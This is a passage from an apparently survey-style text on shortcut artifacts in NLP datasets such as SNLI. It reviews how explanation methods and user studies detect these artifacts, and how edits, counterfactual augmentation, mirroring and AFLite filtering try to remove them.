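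| Method | Tag: known signal | Tag: cause for concern | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known signal | Blur: cause for concern | Blur: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation (keeps only positive gradients) | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

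All four methods marked the tag when it was in the image, but none of them marked the blur well. The methods also tended to mark the tag for normal models, which did not use it. Guided backpropagation was the best at finding a known tag and the most likely to cause a false alarm.

The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't warn users about the flawed model, even though three of the methods show only weak similarity between its heatmaps and a normal model's. Their conclusion is reasonable, because two heatmaps can differ without either one highlighting a tag, and the heatmaps of two normal models may differ just as much. A user with only one model also can't make the comparison.

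They also tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, but the user has to name the concept and collect images that show it. When users tested for the artifacts, it detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur, and it was less prone to false alarms than heatmaps. Its scores for other concepts did not reveal that a model relied on an artifact. The second kind, influential training examples, could reveal an artifact only if the user chose a test image that contained it.

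### The 200-person study

In the user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They saw its predictions either alone or with one kind of explanation. Adebayo and colleagues told a random subset of participants about possible artifacts. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Not told: normal model | Not told: flawed model | Told: normal model | Told: flawed model |
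|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among participants who did not know about possible artifacts, none of the explanation methods led to a median rating below 3, the middle of the scale. Even among those who did know, only the TCAV group rejected the flawed model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective when the artifact was unknown.

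That conclusion depends on what one expects from an explanation. All three kinds of explanation significantly lowered the uninformed participants' ratings of the flawed model, from a median of 4 to 3. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the normal model's rating stayed at 4, so participants apparently noticed some difference. The lower rating would not have stopped anyone from using the flawed model, but it might have prompted a closer look. Influential examples lowered the ratings of both models, so they only made people more sceptical in general.

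The medians are also a coarse measure. Participants who knew about possible artifacts but saw no explanations rated the flawed model higher than the normal one, which is hard to explain except by chance. Of the 200 participants, 99 reported limited or no familiarity with machine learning, so experienced researchers might do better.

These experiments used images, and none tested LIME, so their relevance to word highlights is an inference. The tag resembles a word such as "Posting", which has a definite place in the input and looks odd when highlighted. The blur is more like sentence length or word overlap, which no single highlight can show. If the comparison holds, word highlights should work best for odd words that appear in the inspected texts and would be unreliable for revealing anything else.

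### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations do contain information about unknown artifacts. They first criticised the three similarity measures for barely distinguishing a perfect method from a useless one. In a toy task with simple shapes, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, and perfect heatmaps scored 1.000. On the cause-for-concern measure, noise scored 0.996 and perfect heatmaps scored 0.991.

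Their alternative replaces the human reader with a classifier:

1. Train 100 models on images with an artifact and 100 on images without it.
2. Compute explanations from 70 models of each kind, and train a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of model it came from.
3. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 30 models of each kind.

The classifier's accuracy is the method's score, and 0.5 means guessing. The idea comes from information theory. If the classifier is as good as possible, its average loss in bits is

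loss = 1 − D_JS( explanations of normal models, explanations of flawed models )

where D_JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two kinds of model produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 if the distributions never overlap. In practice the classifiers were not good enough for this equation to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

With heatmaps from integrated gradients, the classifier scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on one set of simple shapes and at least 0.98 on another. It often succeeded even when the images did not contain the artifact and belonged to an unrelated class, scoring 0.59 to 0.69 on the first set and at least 0.98 on the second. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in such heatmaps from which a person could tell that the model was flawed.

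This does not contradict the user study. A high score shows that the information exists, but a person might still not notice it or be able to say what the artifact is. The artifact was also not as unknown as the paper's title suggests. The researchers trained the classifier on 140 models they had already sorted into normal and flawed, and the flawed models in training and in the test all relied on the same artifact. Someone with one dataset and one model would not have such a collection to train on.

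The result may also be specific to images. In the toy task, a perfect heatmap could mark where a stripe would normally be, even if the image had none. A text has no such place for a missing word, so any trace of the artifact would have to appear in the scores of the other words, where a reader would be even less likely to recognise it.

### Highlights that match expectations

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. González and colleagues compare two arguments with the same valid form. One concludes from false premises that no birds can fly, the other that no cats can fly, and people more often reject the one about birds. Time pressure strengthens the bias, and crowd workers are under such pressure because they earn more per hour if they work fast.

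*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) describes a similar "explanation confirmation bias", in which participants rated highlights higher when they matched the words they expected. The researchers noticed the same habit in themselves when they inspected highlights before the study. A reader with this bias would accept a highlight on "nobody" in a contradiction without checking further.

Odd highlights may have the opposite effect. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (2024) argues that when an explanation conflicts with a strong prior belief, it draws people's attention to the feature and they overestimate its role. The paper bases this argument on earlier psychological research rather than on measurements of artifact searches. If both effects occur, reviewers will report too many strange tokens and too few familiar words, so the experiments on the model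 are needed for both kinds of highlight.

Readers can also misjudge how strongly a highlight marks a word. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), people judged how important each word in a highlighted sentence was to the model. Their judgments depended partly on irrelevant factors such as word length, even though the highlight showed the importance directly.

People are poor judges of whether an explanation helped them. In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024), participants predicted a detector's decisions before and after seeing explanations. Those who saw LIME's explanations did 13.12% worse afterwards, yet LIME received the highest ratings for usefulness. Accuracy rose slightly with SHAP and anchors, but not significantly.

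Some recent studies of text explanations still rely on ratings. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake reviews. They then had a language model write explanations based on the cues these people mentioned, such as personal detail and a coherent story. In a study with 166 participants, these explanations received higher ratings than word highlights for understandability, satisfaction, trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions.

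An explanation written in terms of familiar cues could hide an artifact by making a model that relies on an odd token appear to judge reviews as a person would. Naveed and colleagues object that highlighted words often reflect correlations the model has learned instead of cues that people find meaningful, but someone looking for artifacts needs to see those correlations.

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) also studies perceptions. Participants saw the five most important words for each prediction of a classifier that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science, and some could correct these words. The classifier's real accuracy was 80% in every round, so the study can measure changes in perceived accuracy, but it does not test whether participants can find an artifact.

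Researchers have also begun to replace human readers with language models, because human studies are hard to run at scale. They usually test whether the reader can predict a model's output from the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can bypass the explanation in such tests. If a language model worked out the answer from the text alone, even a useless highlight would look informative, and the language model's success would be weak evidence of what a person would notice.

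### Giving readers something to look for

People may find lists of words for a whole model more useful than highlights of single predictions. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers to edit hotel reviews so that a fake-review detector became less confident in its original prediction. When the detector was BERT, workers did no better with popular methods for explaining single predictions than with no explanation. They did better when shown word weights from a linear model trained to imitate BERT. This result supports pooling highlights before showing them to people, because the workers needed to know which words affected the model, although they were not looking for artifacts.

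Adebayo and colleagues recommend using heatmaps to confirm a suspicion about a visible artifact. This means choosing inputs that contain the artifact and generating heatmaps for the label it favours. The user first needs a list of possible artifacts, which the language-model search by Ravuru and Srivastava can provide, along with a type (lexical, structural or relational) and a short justification for each. But knowing what to look for may not be enough, since participants who knew about possible artifacts still did not reject the flawed model when they used SmoothGrad.

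A team can test its reviewers by planting an artifact in a copy of the data without telling them what it is. The reviewers should also examine a model trained without the artifact, because otherwise someone who reports a problem in every model would appear to have found it.

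## Repairing a dataset by deleting words and editing examples

The simplest repair is to delete the suspicious words and train the model again. Ribeiro and colleagues had crowd workers do this for the newsgroup classifier that recognised atheist posts by words such as "Posting". Each worker saw ten posts, with ten words in each highlighted by LIME, and marked the words to delete before retraining. Ten workers produced ten new classifiers. Five more workers then repeated the process on each of these, and another five on each of the results, which gave 250 classifiers after three rounds.

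The cleaned classifiers did much better than the original on the new web pages about the two topics, where the original had done little better than guessing. On average, workers deleted about 200 words and spent just under 11 minutes in total to produce each final classifier. They did not know that the web pages existed, so they could not have picked words to suit that test. They also largely agreed on which words to delete. Of the 200 words, 174 were marked by at least half of the workers and 68 by all of them. When the posts were chosen at random instead of by submodular pick, the workers removed only 157 words and the classifiers improved less. Deleting words helped, but no group worked without LIME, so the experiment does not show how much the highlights contributed.

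Deletion suits this task because the suspicious words have nothing to do with religion. A post without "Posting" and "Host" still contains "God" or "church", which is enough to identify the topic. But NLI depends on the meaning of many of its suspicious words. Without "not", a model can't distinguish "The man is not sleeping" from "The man is sleeping", although one may contradict the premise and the other follow from it. Deletion would also miss the many weaker clues in SNLI, including the length of the hypothesis. A repair for NLI therefore has to keep the words and change how often they occur with each label.

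### How writers' habits skew a word

Gardner and colleagues explain such skews with a simple model. They start from a "competency problem", a task in which no single word should carry information about the label. In an ideal sample of film reviews for such a task, "amazing" would occur equally often in positive and negative reviews. An annotator draws reviews from this sample one at a time. If a review is negative and contains "amazing", the annotator rejects it with probability r and draws another.

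All the positive reviews with "amazing" stay in the dataset, but only a share 1 − r of the negative ones do. The share of positive labels among reviews with the word is therefore

1 / ( 1 + (1 − r) ) = 1 / (2 − r)

If the annotator never rejects a review, the share is 50%. With r = 0.1 it is 53%, with r = 0.5 it is 67%, and with r = 1 the word occurs only in positive reviews. People don't write reviews this way, and Gardner and colleagues use the procedure only to approximate the result of human bias.

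Collecting more data in the same way does not remove the skew, as with the weak links in SNLI. With r = 0.1, the observed share will usually fall between 43% and 63% when the word occurs 100 times, and between 51.6% and 53.6% when it occurs 10,000 times. The share therefore settles at 53% instead of 50%.

Adding annotators helps only if their habits differ. One person may overuse "amazing" in positive reviews and another in negative ones, and these biases partly cancel out, but habits that come from shared instructions or from how people generally use a word do not. Gardner and colleagues suggest reducing the influence of the instructions by showing writers images instead of text, or by giving them random words to include.

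### Edit sensitivity

Another option is to make local edits, which are small changes to existing examples that people then label again. Gardner and colleagues analysed a procedure that draws a random example from a biased dataset, edits it and puts the result in a new dataset. The outcome for a given word depends on two probabilities, both calculated over the edited texts that contain the word:

- **s, the edit sensitivity:** the probability that the edit changed the label.
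- **e:** the probability that the edit added the word, so that the original text did not contain it.

For a task with two labels, their result can take this form:

share of positive labels in the edited set = 1/2 + r(1 − e)(1 − 2s) / ( 2(2 − r) )

Their Proposition 1 is that the share is exactly one half only if r, 1 − e or 1 − 2s is zero, which leaves three ways to get unbiased edited data. The original data can already be unbiased (r = 0) and need no repair. The edits can flip every feature, so that any word in an edited text is new (e = 1), but this would produce nonsense. The only practical option is for the edits to change the label half of the time (s = 1/2). Half of the word's occurrences then switch labels, so the two labels end up equally common whichever one the word favoured before.

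The proposition does not cover tasks with three labels, such as NLI. By the same reasoning, edits to NLI examples should change the label two thirds of the time, with each of the other two labels equally likely.

The proof assumes that words occur independently of each other and that adding a word is unrelated to changing the label. Gardner and colleagues admit that human edits can't meet these conditions, since an editor adds a word like "terrible" in order to make a review negative. They therefore treat the result as a guideline, which is to change the label about half of the time, whichever words the edit touches, and to monitor both the edit sensitivity and the word counts.

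They compared the guideline with edits that researchers had made to two existing datasets. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the median edit sensitivity of the words was 0.43. Many words in the original questions favoured "yes", but almost none in the edited questions had a significant link to either answer. In the film reviews, every edit changed the label, so the sensitivity was 1.00, and the edited reviews had as many word artifacts as the originals. Both results fit the theory, though two datasets are not much evidence.

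These results describe only the edited texts. People usually train on the originals and the edits together, which changes the best sensitivity. The table uses the formula with r = 0.5 and assumes that every edit leaves the word in place.

| Edits that change the label | Positive share, edited reviews only | Positive share, originals and edits together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 67% |
| Half | 50% | 58% |
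| All | 33% | 50% |

If editors leave a word alone, changing every label reverses that word's skew in the edited reviews, which cancels the original skew when the two sets are combined. A sensitivity of 1.00 is therefore a good choice for combined data when the word is left alone, but editors usually change the words that express the label.

### Replacing "amazing" with "terrible"

Suppose that "amazing" occurs in 400 positive and 200 negative reviews, and editors rewrite all 600 to flip the label. In 300 of the positive reviews, they replace "amazing" with "terrible". In the other 100, they keep "amazing" and change something else. They also keep it in the 200 negative reviews that they make positive.

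| Reviews with "amazing" | Positive | Negative | Positive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 400 | 200 | 67% |
| Edited versions | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| Together | 600 | 300 | 67% |

The edits changed every label, but "amazing" is exactly as predictive as before. They also added 300 uses of "terrible", all negative, which strengthens a second artifact. If the editors had kept "amazing" in all 600 reviews, the combined data would contain 600 positive and 600 negative uses of it. Real editors may do worse than these hypothetical ones, because they also insert "amazing" into other reviews that they make positive. With 100 such insertions, the share of its uses that are positive would rise to 70%.

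One can object that "amazing" should predict a positive review because it would in any realistic sample. If so, it is an artifact only under the competency view, not under the definition with D and D*. The same arithmetic applies to "nobody" in SNLI, where the skew clearly comes from the writers. The quickest way to turn a contradiction with "nobody" into an entailment is to remove the word, and the examples that still contain it remain as skewed toward contradiction as before.

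### Counterfactually augmented data

The best-known attempt to repair datasets with local edits is counterfactually augmented data. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) collected it for film reviews and SNLI in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They gave crowd workers an example and a new label, and asked them to revise the text to fit the new label while keeping it coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. For NLI, some workers edited the premise and others the hypothesis, writing one version for each of the two other labels. Three other workers checked each NLI pair. Revising a review took about five minutes, and revising an NLI sentence took about four. Workers earned $0.65 per revision, and the whole study cost $10,778.

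The table shows BERT's accuracy after training on originals alone or on a mix of originals and edits. For each task, the two training sets were the same size (3,400 reviews or 8,300 NLI pairs).

| Test set | Trained on originals only (%) | Trained on originals and edits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 90.2 | 88.5 |
| Edited film reviews | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Amazon product reviews | 80.0 | 85.1 |
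| Twitter posts | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3 | 89.4 |
| Original SNLI pairs | 77.8 | 73.5 |
| Edited SNLI pairs | 55.4 | 67.1 |

The results on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp are the strongest evidence for the method, because those texts came from other sources and nobody had edited them. Across five types of model and these three test sets, the mixture did better in 14 of 15 comparisons. The gains on edited texts are weaker evidence because the same pool of workers edited the training and test examples, so a model could also gain by learning their editing habits.

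Kaushik and colleagues also showed which artifacts the edits remove. In the original reviews, "romantic" predicted a positive label and "horror" a negative one. Editors had no reason to change either word, so each occurs about equally often with both labels in the combined data, and a linear classifier stopped using them. Editing works well in this case because every label changes and the word stays.

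The words that editors did change resemble those in the invented example. "Amazing" was among the ten words they inserted most often to make a review positive, and "bad" was among the ten they inserted most often to make one negative. Kaushik and colleagues regard such words as legitimate evidence of sentiment, so they did not aim to balance them.

Another of their experiments confirms that deletion alone is not enough. They deleted the worker-edited passages from the training reviews, which removed most of the wording that expressed an opinion. Three simple classifiers trained on the remaining text still classified 58% to 60% of ordinary reviews correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. That text should fit either label, so the classifiers must have used clues such as the genre.

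In NLI, the edits weakened the clues in the hypothesis. A hypothesis-only model trained on 8,300 original pairs had 60.2% accuracy on original SNLI pairs, and this fell to 44.0% after the edits. Always guessing the most common label gives 34.7%. Comparing the 44% with the 69% accuracy of a model trained on 500,000 pairs would overstate the drop.

The edits may also leave traces. BERT distinguished original film reviews from edited ones with 77.3% accuracy. Both sets contain both labels, so whether a review was edited does not by itself predict its label. But a model that detects edits could keep its old shortcut for "horror" in original reviews and reverse it in edited ones. The risk seems smaller in NLI, where BERT's accuracy at distinguishing original from edited examples was within about three points of always guessing the majority class.

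### No better generalisation in NLI

Kaushik and colleagues did not test their NLI models on another dataset. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) ran such a test with RoBERTa in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained separate models on the 8,300 original and edited pairs, on five random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 original pairs from which the edits came, then tested all the models on MultiNLI.

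Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals improved accuracy on MultiNLI, but adding ordinary SNLI pairs improved it as much. One likely reason the edits did no better is that each repeats most of its original, which makes the data less varied. The augmented set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in ordinary SNLI data of the same size. If an edit takes a worker as long as a new example, there is no clear reason to pay for edits as training data.

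RoBERTa did worse on a negation test after training on the augmented data than after training on the 1,700 originals alone. The test adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every MultiNLI hypothesis. The phrase doesn't affect the correct label, but it contains a word that models associate with contradiction. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened this association. They still recommend edited examples for testing models, where each edit can show whether a model notices a small change in meaning.

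### Why narrow edits fail

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, attribute these results to the lack of variety in the edits. In one example, a premise describing two children eating a pizza next to their mother entails the hypothesis that the two children are eating something. An editor makes the hypothesis a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The two hypotheses have opposite labels and differ only in the verb, so every other word, including "two", looks irrelevant. A model trained on many such pairs learns to compare verbs and may miss the contradiction when someone changes "two" to "three".

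They prove a version of this for a linear model whose input has some features that are relevant to the label and others that are only accidentally linked to it. If the edits change all the relevant features and nothing else, a model trained on the originals and edits does not use the accidental ones. If the edits change only some of the relevant features, the model does not use the rest either, because they look as uninformative as the accidental ones.

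The resulting model can be worse than one trained without any edits. Joshi and He measure how strongly each group of features indicates the label, scaled so that all the relevant features together have a strength of 1 and so do the accidental ones. Edits then increase the error whenever the strength of the edited features is below

(1 + √13) / 6 ≈ 0.77

The error here is the distance from an ideal model's output on test data without the accidental link. The threshold depends on these simplifying assumptions, but it shows that edits covering most of the relevant features can still do harm.

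They then sorted the SNLI edits of Kaushik and colleagues by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 700 original examples and their 700 edited versions. The table shows accuracy on test examples of four types.

| Training data (1,400 examples) | Single words replaced | Words inserted | Numbers and quantities changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
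| Edits that replace single words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Edits that insert words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Edits that replace short phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by about 4 points and lowered it on negation by 14. Training on phrase replacements transferred best, probably because that category includes many other changes. When Joshi and He kept the number of examples at 1,400 but added more types of edit, accuracy on MultiNLI rose, which supports their explanation.

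It also helps reconcile the earlier studies. On MultiNLI, edited data was better than ordinary SNLI data only below about 2,000 examples. As examples are added, ordinary data covers more relevant features, while the editors keep making the same kinds of change. The effect of editing also depends on the model. BERT scored 60.2% with edits and 59.7% without, but RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% without.

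Joshi and He also confirmed that the edits made known artifacts worse. Contradictions made up a larger share of the hypotheses with "no", "not" or "n't" in the edited data than in the originals. Workers who had to create a contradiction apparently tended to use negation words, as the original SNLI writers had. Accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6% on the test with the added phrase, and from 63.3% to 55.7% on real MultiNLI examples that contain a negation but are not contradictions.

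Word overlap also became more predictive. Among pairs whose premise contained over 90% of the hypothesis's words, the share labeled entailment was larger in the edited data. We can't tell whether this made models rely more on overlap, because they scored below 10% on the non-entailed half of HANS with or without the edits.

### Edits written by language models

Language models can write edits cheaply and produce several versions of each, and the first results were promising. *DISCO* (2022) reports that 83% of its generated NLI edits changed the label as intended, one point more than for human edits, and that they improved results on seven robustness tests by an average of 6%. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) allowed looser rewrites of film reviews instead of minimal ones. These rewrites helped more than crowd workers' edits on most test sets from other sources, which is what we would expect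 if variety matters. The crowd workers' edits still helped more on tests made of human-written edits.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* changes only the premise, which suits words such as "nobody". GPT-5 mini rewrote the premises of SNLI examples that contained one of the 20 most suspicious word pairs for a label, and two models had to approve each edit. In the resulting test set, only half of the uses of "nobody is" were in contradictions. ELECTRA, a small model, originally labelled both versions of an example correctly in 63.5% of cases. Further training on the edited data raised this to 81.0%.

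Further training on only the edited examples and their originals lowered accuracy on ordinary SNLI from 89.4% to 84.1%. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary examples, randomly reselected for each pass through the data, kept accuracy at 88.4% on ordinary SNLI and 81.0% on the edited test examples. But the edited test examples came from the same pipeline as the training examples, and the study has no test on another dataset such as MultiNLI or HANS.

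The edits also left the clues for neutral almost untouched. The pipeline turned entailment into contradiction and the reverse, and turned neutral examples into one or the other, but never created a new neutral example. Neutral therefore makes up one sixth of the edited set instead of one third. In SNLI, "tall human" occurs almost only in neutral hypotheses, which is three times the rate expected by chance. In the edited set it would be neutral half of the time, which is still three times the chance rate, so its PMI with the neutral label has not changed. *SALAD* (2025) edits NLI examples only from entailment to contradiction and back, leaving neutral out.

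The labels may also have shifted. The two judges were prompted to assume that anything the premise does not mention does not exist. Under that rule, a hypothesis that adds a dog to the scene contradicts the premise, whereas in SNLI it may be neutral.

### Checking the labels of generated edits

An edit with the wrong label can do more harm than no edit. In *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters wrote edits using two methods, and 90 people labelled a sample. They judged that only 42% to 73% of the film review edits had changed the sentiment, depending on the model and method. A pipeline that assumed every edit had worked would have mislabelled the rest. For SNLI, they judged that every sampled edit had changed the label. This result should be treated with caution, because agreement between the annotators was only moderate. SNLI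 also has three labels, so an edit can change the label to one that wasn't intended.

Even the best automatic judges differed from people by 22.8 percentage points on average in the share of edits they marked as changing the label. Judges agreed most often with people when they came from a different model family than the editor and had not been trained on the dataset. In the SNLI pipeline above, by contrast, GPT-5 mini was both the editor and one of the two judges. Models trained on the dataset were poor judges even though they were the most accurate on ordinary examples, perhaps because they applied the dataset's shortcuts to the edits. Wang and colleagues conclude that people still need to check the edits.

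The quality of the edits also affects the training results. *Macro* (2026) compared several sources of generated edits on two multilingual classification datasets. Edits from one competing method lowered accuracy by 0.8% and 2.2%, and only the paper's own edits raised it on both datasets. The differences are small because ordinary training had already achieved most of the possible gain.

### New artifacts from generated text

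Generated text can contain the same clues as text written by people. When Proebsting and Poliak trained a hypothesis-only BERT on the human SNLI data and tested it on GPT-4's hypotheses, it got 88% right, more than on SNLI itself. Adding such text to SNLI could therefore strengthen the existing artifacts as well as create new ones. GPT-4 wrote these hypotheses as new text, and editing an existing example gives a model fewer chances to repeat its usual phrases. But if an editing model keeps inserting the same words, the result is the "terrible" problem on a larger scale.

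Edits can also change more than the editor intended. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) studies reward models, which score language models' answers during training. A language model rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one respect, such as accuracy, but the rewrite may also change irrelevant features. If the improved answers tend to be longer, for example, the reward model may learn to prefer longer answers. The method therefore adds pairs of answers that differ only in irrelevant ways and labels them as ties.

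*CoBA* (2025) tries to counter several artifacts at once. A language model breaks each text into short subject-relation-object statements, and the method changes these and builds a new text from them. This allows larger changes than a minimal edit. However, the paper found that data generated to correct one model's biases may not work for another, which limits the value of publishing a repaired dataset.

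The "amazing" example suggests that after each batch of edits, whoever wrote them, one should compare every word's label shares in the combined data with its shares in the original data. The comparison should include words that the editors inserted, because checking only the words suspected at the start would show that "amazing" is still skewed but would miss "terrible". Gardner and colleagues also recommend using different editing procedures for training and test data, so that a model can't score well on the test by learning the editors' habits.

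### Editing the input at prediction time

If the dataset is not available or retraining is too expensive, one can edit the model's input instead. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, propose this for shortcuts that the user already knows. A second language model rewrites the text once for each possible value of the shortcut, for example with male and with female names and pronouns in a biography. The classifier labels every version, and the method averages the results:

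prediction(x) = Σ w_v · f( x rewritten with value v )

Here f is the classifier's probability, and the weights w_v add up to 1. With fixed weights, the prediction no longer depends on which value the original text had.

Suppose two thirds of the positive training texts have value A and one third value B, while the negative texts have the opposite proportions. A text whose relevant content gives a 0.80 probability of being positive would get 0.89 with value A and 0.67 with value B. The average is 0.78, close to the correct 0.80. Matton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, fixed weights always rank texts in the right order, although the probabilities are slightly off. They also describe weights that would remove this error, based on the probability the language model assigns to each version. These weights can be wrong when rewriting towards one value produces longer or less fluent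 text, so the method checks for such problems and uses equal weights if there are any.

In tests with six language models on two classification tasks, the method often came close to training on balanced data. It assumes that the shortcut can be edited without changing anything relevant to the label. That is reasonable for a name in a biography, but "nobody" in an NLI hypothesis affects the correct label, so averaging over versions with and without it would combine predictions for examples that can have different correct labels.

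## Repairing a dataset by filtering and balancing

Dataset builders can apply one rule to the whole dataset instead of editing suspicious examples one at a time. They can add a mirrored copy of every example, in which the same wording has a different label, or remove examples that a model classifies too easily. Both are forms of balancing, because they are meant to stop features from predicting the label. They can remove artifacts that nobody has identified, but stronger models have kept learning clues from the repaired data.

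### Mirrored examples

VQA is a dataset of questions about images, but models could answer many of the questions without the image. VQA 2.0 pairs each question with a second image that changes the answer (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022, *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*). A model that ignores the images gives the same answer to "Who is wearing glasses?" both times, so it gets at most one right.

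*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) applied the same idea to text. In the paper's task, a model reads a claim and a reason and picks the assumption that connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines do not redirect to Google. The wrong assumption is that all other search engines redirect to Google, which would support the opposite claim.

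The best of 20 BERT runs got 77% of the examples right, close to the 80% that untrained people averaged. But in 64% of the examples only one of the two assumptions contained "not", and that assumption was right 61% of the time. Niven and Kao therefore added a copy of each test example with the claim negated. The copy keeps the reason and both assumptions, but the other assumption is now the right one, so every word occurs equally often in right and wrong assumptions. They trained BERT on the original data and compared its best runs on the two test sets.

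| What BERT received | Original test set (%) | With mirrored copies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and assumptions | 77.0 | 53.3 |
| Reason and assumptions | 75.0 | 50.2 |
| Claim and assumptions | 73.2 | 51.8 |
| Assumptions only | 71.2 | 50.2 |

A model that doesn't see the claim can't tell the original from its copy, so it should get one of them right and score about 50%. The full model, which sees the claim, could have told them apart but scored hardly better.

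Niven and Kao also use results from the original test set to argue that clues explain all of BERT's 77% accuracy. They start with the 71% BERT reached when given only the assumptions, then add the gains from including the reason (4 points) and the claim (2 points), which brings the total to 77%. This argument is weaker because it compares best runs. On average across runs, adding the reason or the claim to the assumptions lowered accuracy.

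Mirroring the training data as well does not solve the problem. BERT trained this way did better than chance, but Niven and Kao attribute this to word combinations across the claim and the assumptions, which mirroring does not remove. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the dataset, had also tried mirrored training examples, but its simpler neural models learned nothing from them.

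The method also needs a simple change that reliably gives the opposite label. In NLI, a neutral hypothesis stays neutral when negated, so mirroring SNLI this way would leave the clues for the neutral label unchanged.

### Adversarial filtering and AFLite

Filtering does not require a rule for changing labels. The first version, adversarial filtering, suits multiple-choice tests whose wrong answers come from a language model. Dataset builders generate more wrong answers than they need, train a classifier to detect them, and replace the ones it detects until it can no longer do so reliably. They have to retrain the classifier in every round, which takes a lot of computation with a large model.

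AFLite, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced for a test of common sense, works on finished datasets and trains a large model only once. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI in these steps:

1. Train RoBERTa on a random tenth of the data and set that tenth aside. Use the trained model to turn every other example into a list of numbers.
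2. Split these examples at random into two parts. Train a linear classifier on the numbers from one part and test it on the other.
3. Repeat step 2 with many different splits, and give each example a predictability score:

   score(i) = correct predictions for example i / all predictions for example i

4. Remove the k examples with the highest scores, leaving out any whose score is below a threshold.
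5. Go back to step 2 with the remaining examples. Stop when fewer than k examples reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to its minimum size.

Repeating the filtering matters. When Le Bras and colleagues removed the same number of examples in one round with a single model, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the remaining data, compared with 62.6% after the full procedure. The table shows accuracy on SNLI before and after strict filtering, and on a random sample of the same size.

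| | All of SNLI (550,000 examples) | Random 92,000 | Filtered 92,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |

Le Bras and colleagues take RoBERTa's 30-point drop as a sign that artifacts had inflated its score. But AFLite removes the examples that are easiest for a classifier using RoBERTa's features, so RoBERTa's score would fall even if the dataset had no artifacts. The drop in the hypothesis-only score is better evidence that artifacts became weaker, though at 48.5%, many probably remain. People also did worse on the filtered data, so the filter must have removed some examples that were easy for reasons other than artifacts.

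Tests on other datasets avoid this circularity. For these tests, Le Bras and colleagues used a milder filter that kept 182,000 examples. The table shows accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS, the test set for word-overlap shortcuts.

| Shortcut | All of SNLI | Random 182,000 | Filtered 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 88.4 | 56.6 | 94.1 |
| Subsequence | 28.2 | 19.6 | 46.3 |
| Constituent | 21.7 | 13.8 | 38.5 |

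Training on a third of the data gave better results than training on all of it, although the filter was given no information about overlap. However, the table leaves out the entailed half of HANS, and a model that predicted entailment less often would also improve on the other half. Results on other tests were mixed. After further training on the first round of ANLI, the model that started from filtered data reached 65.1% accuracy, compared with 58.5% for the one that started from all of SNLI. On a test of who did what to whom in a sentence, the model trained on filtered data scored 69.9%, compared with 72.6% for the one trained on the full data.

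### Dataset cartography

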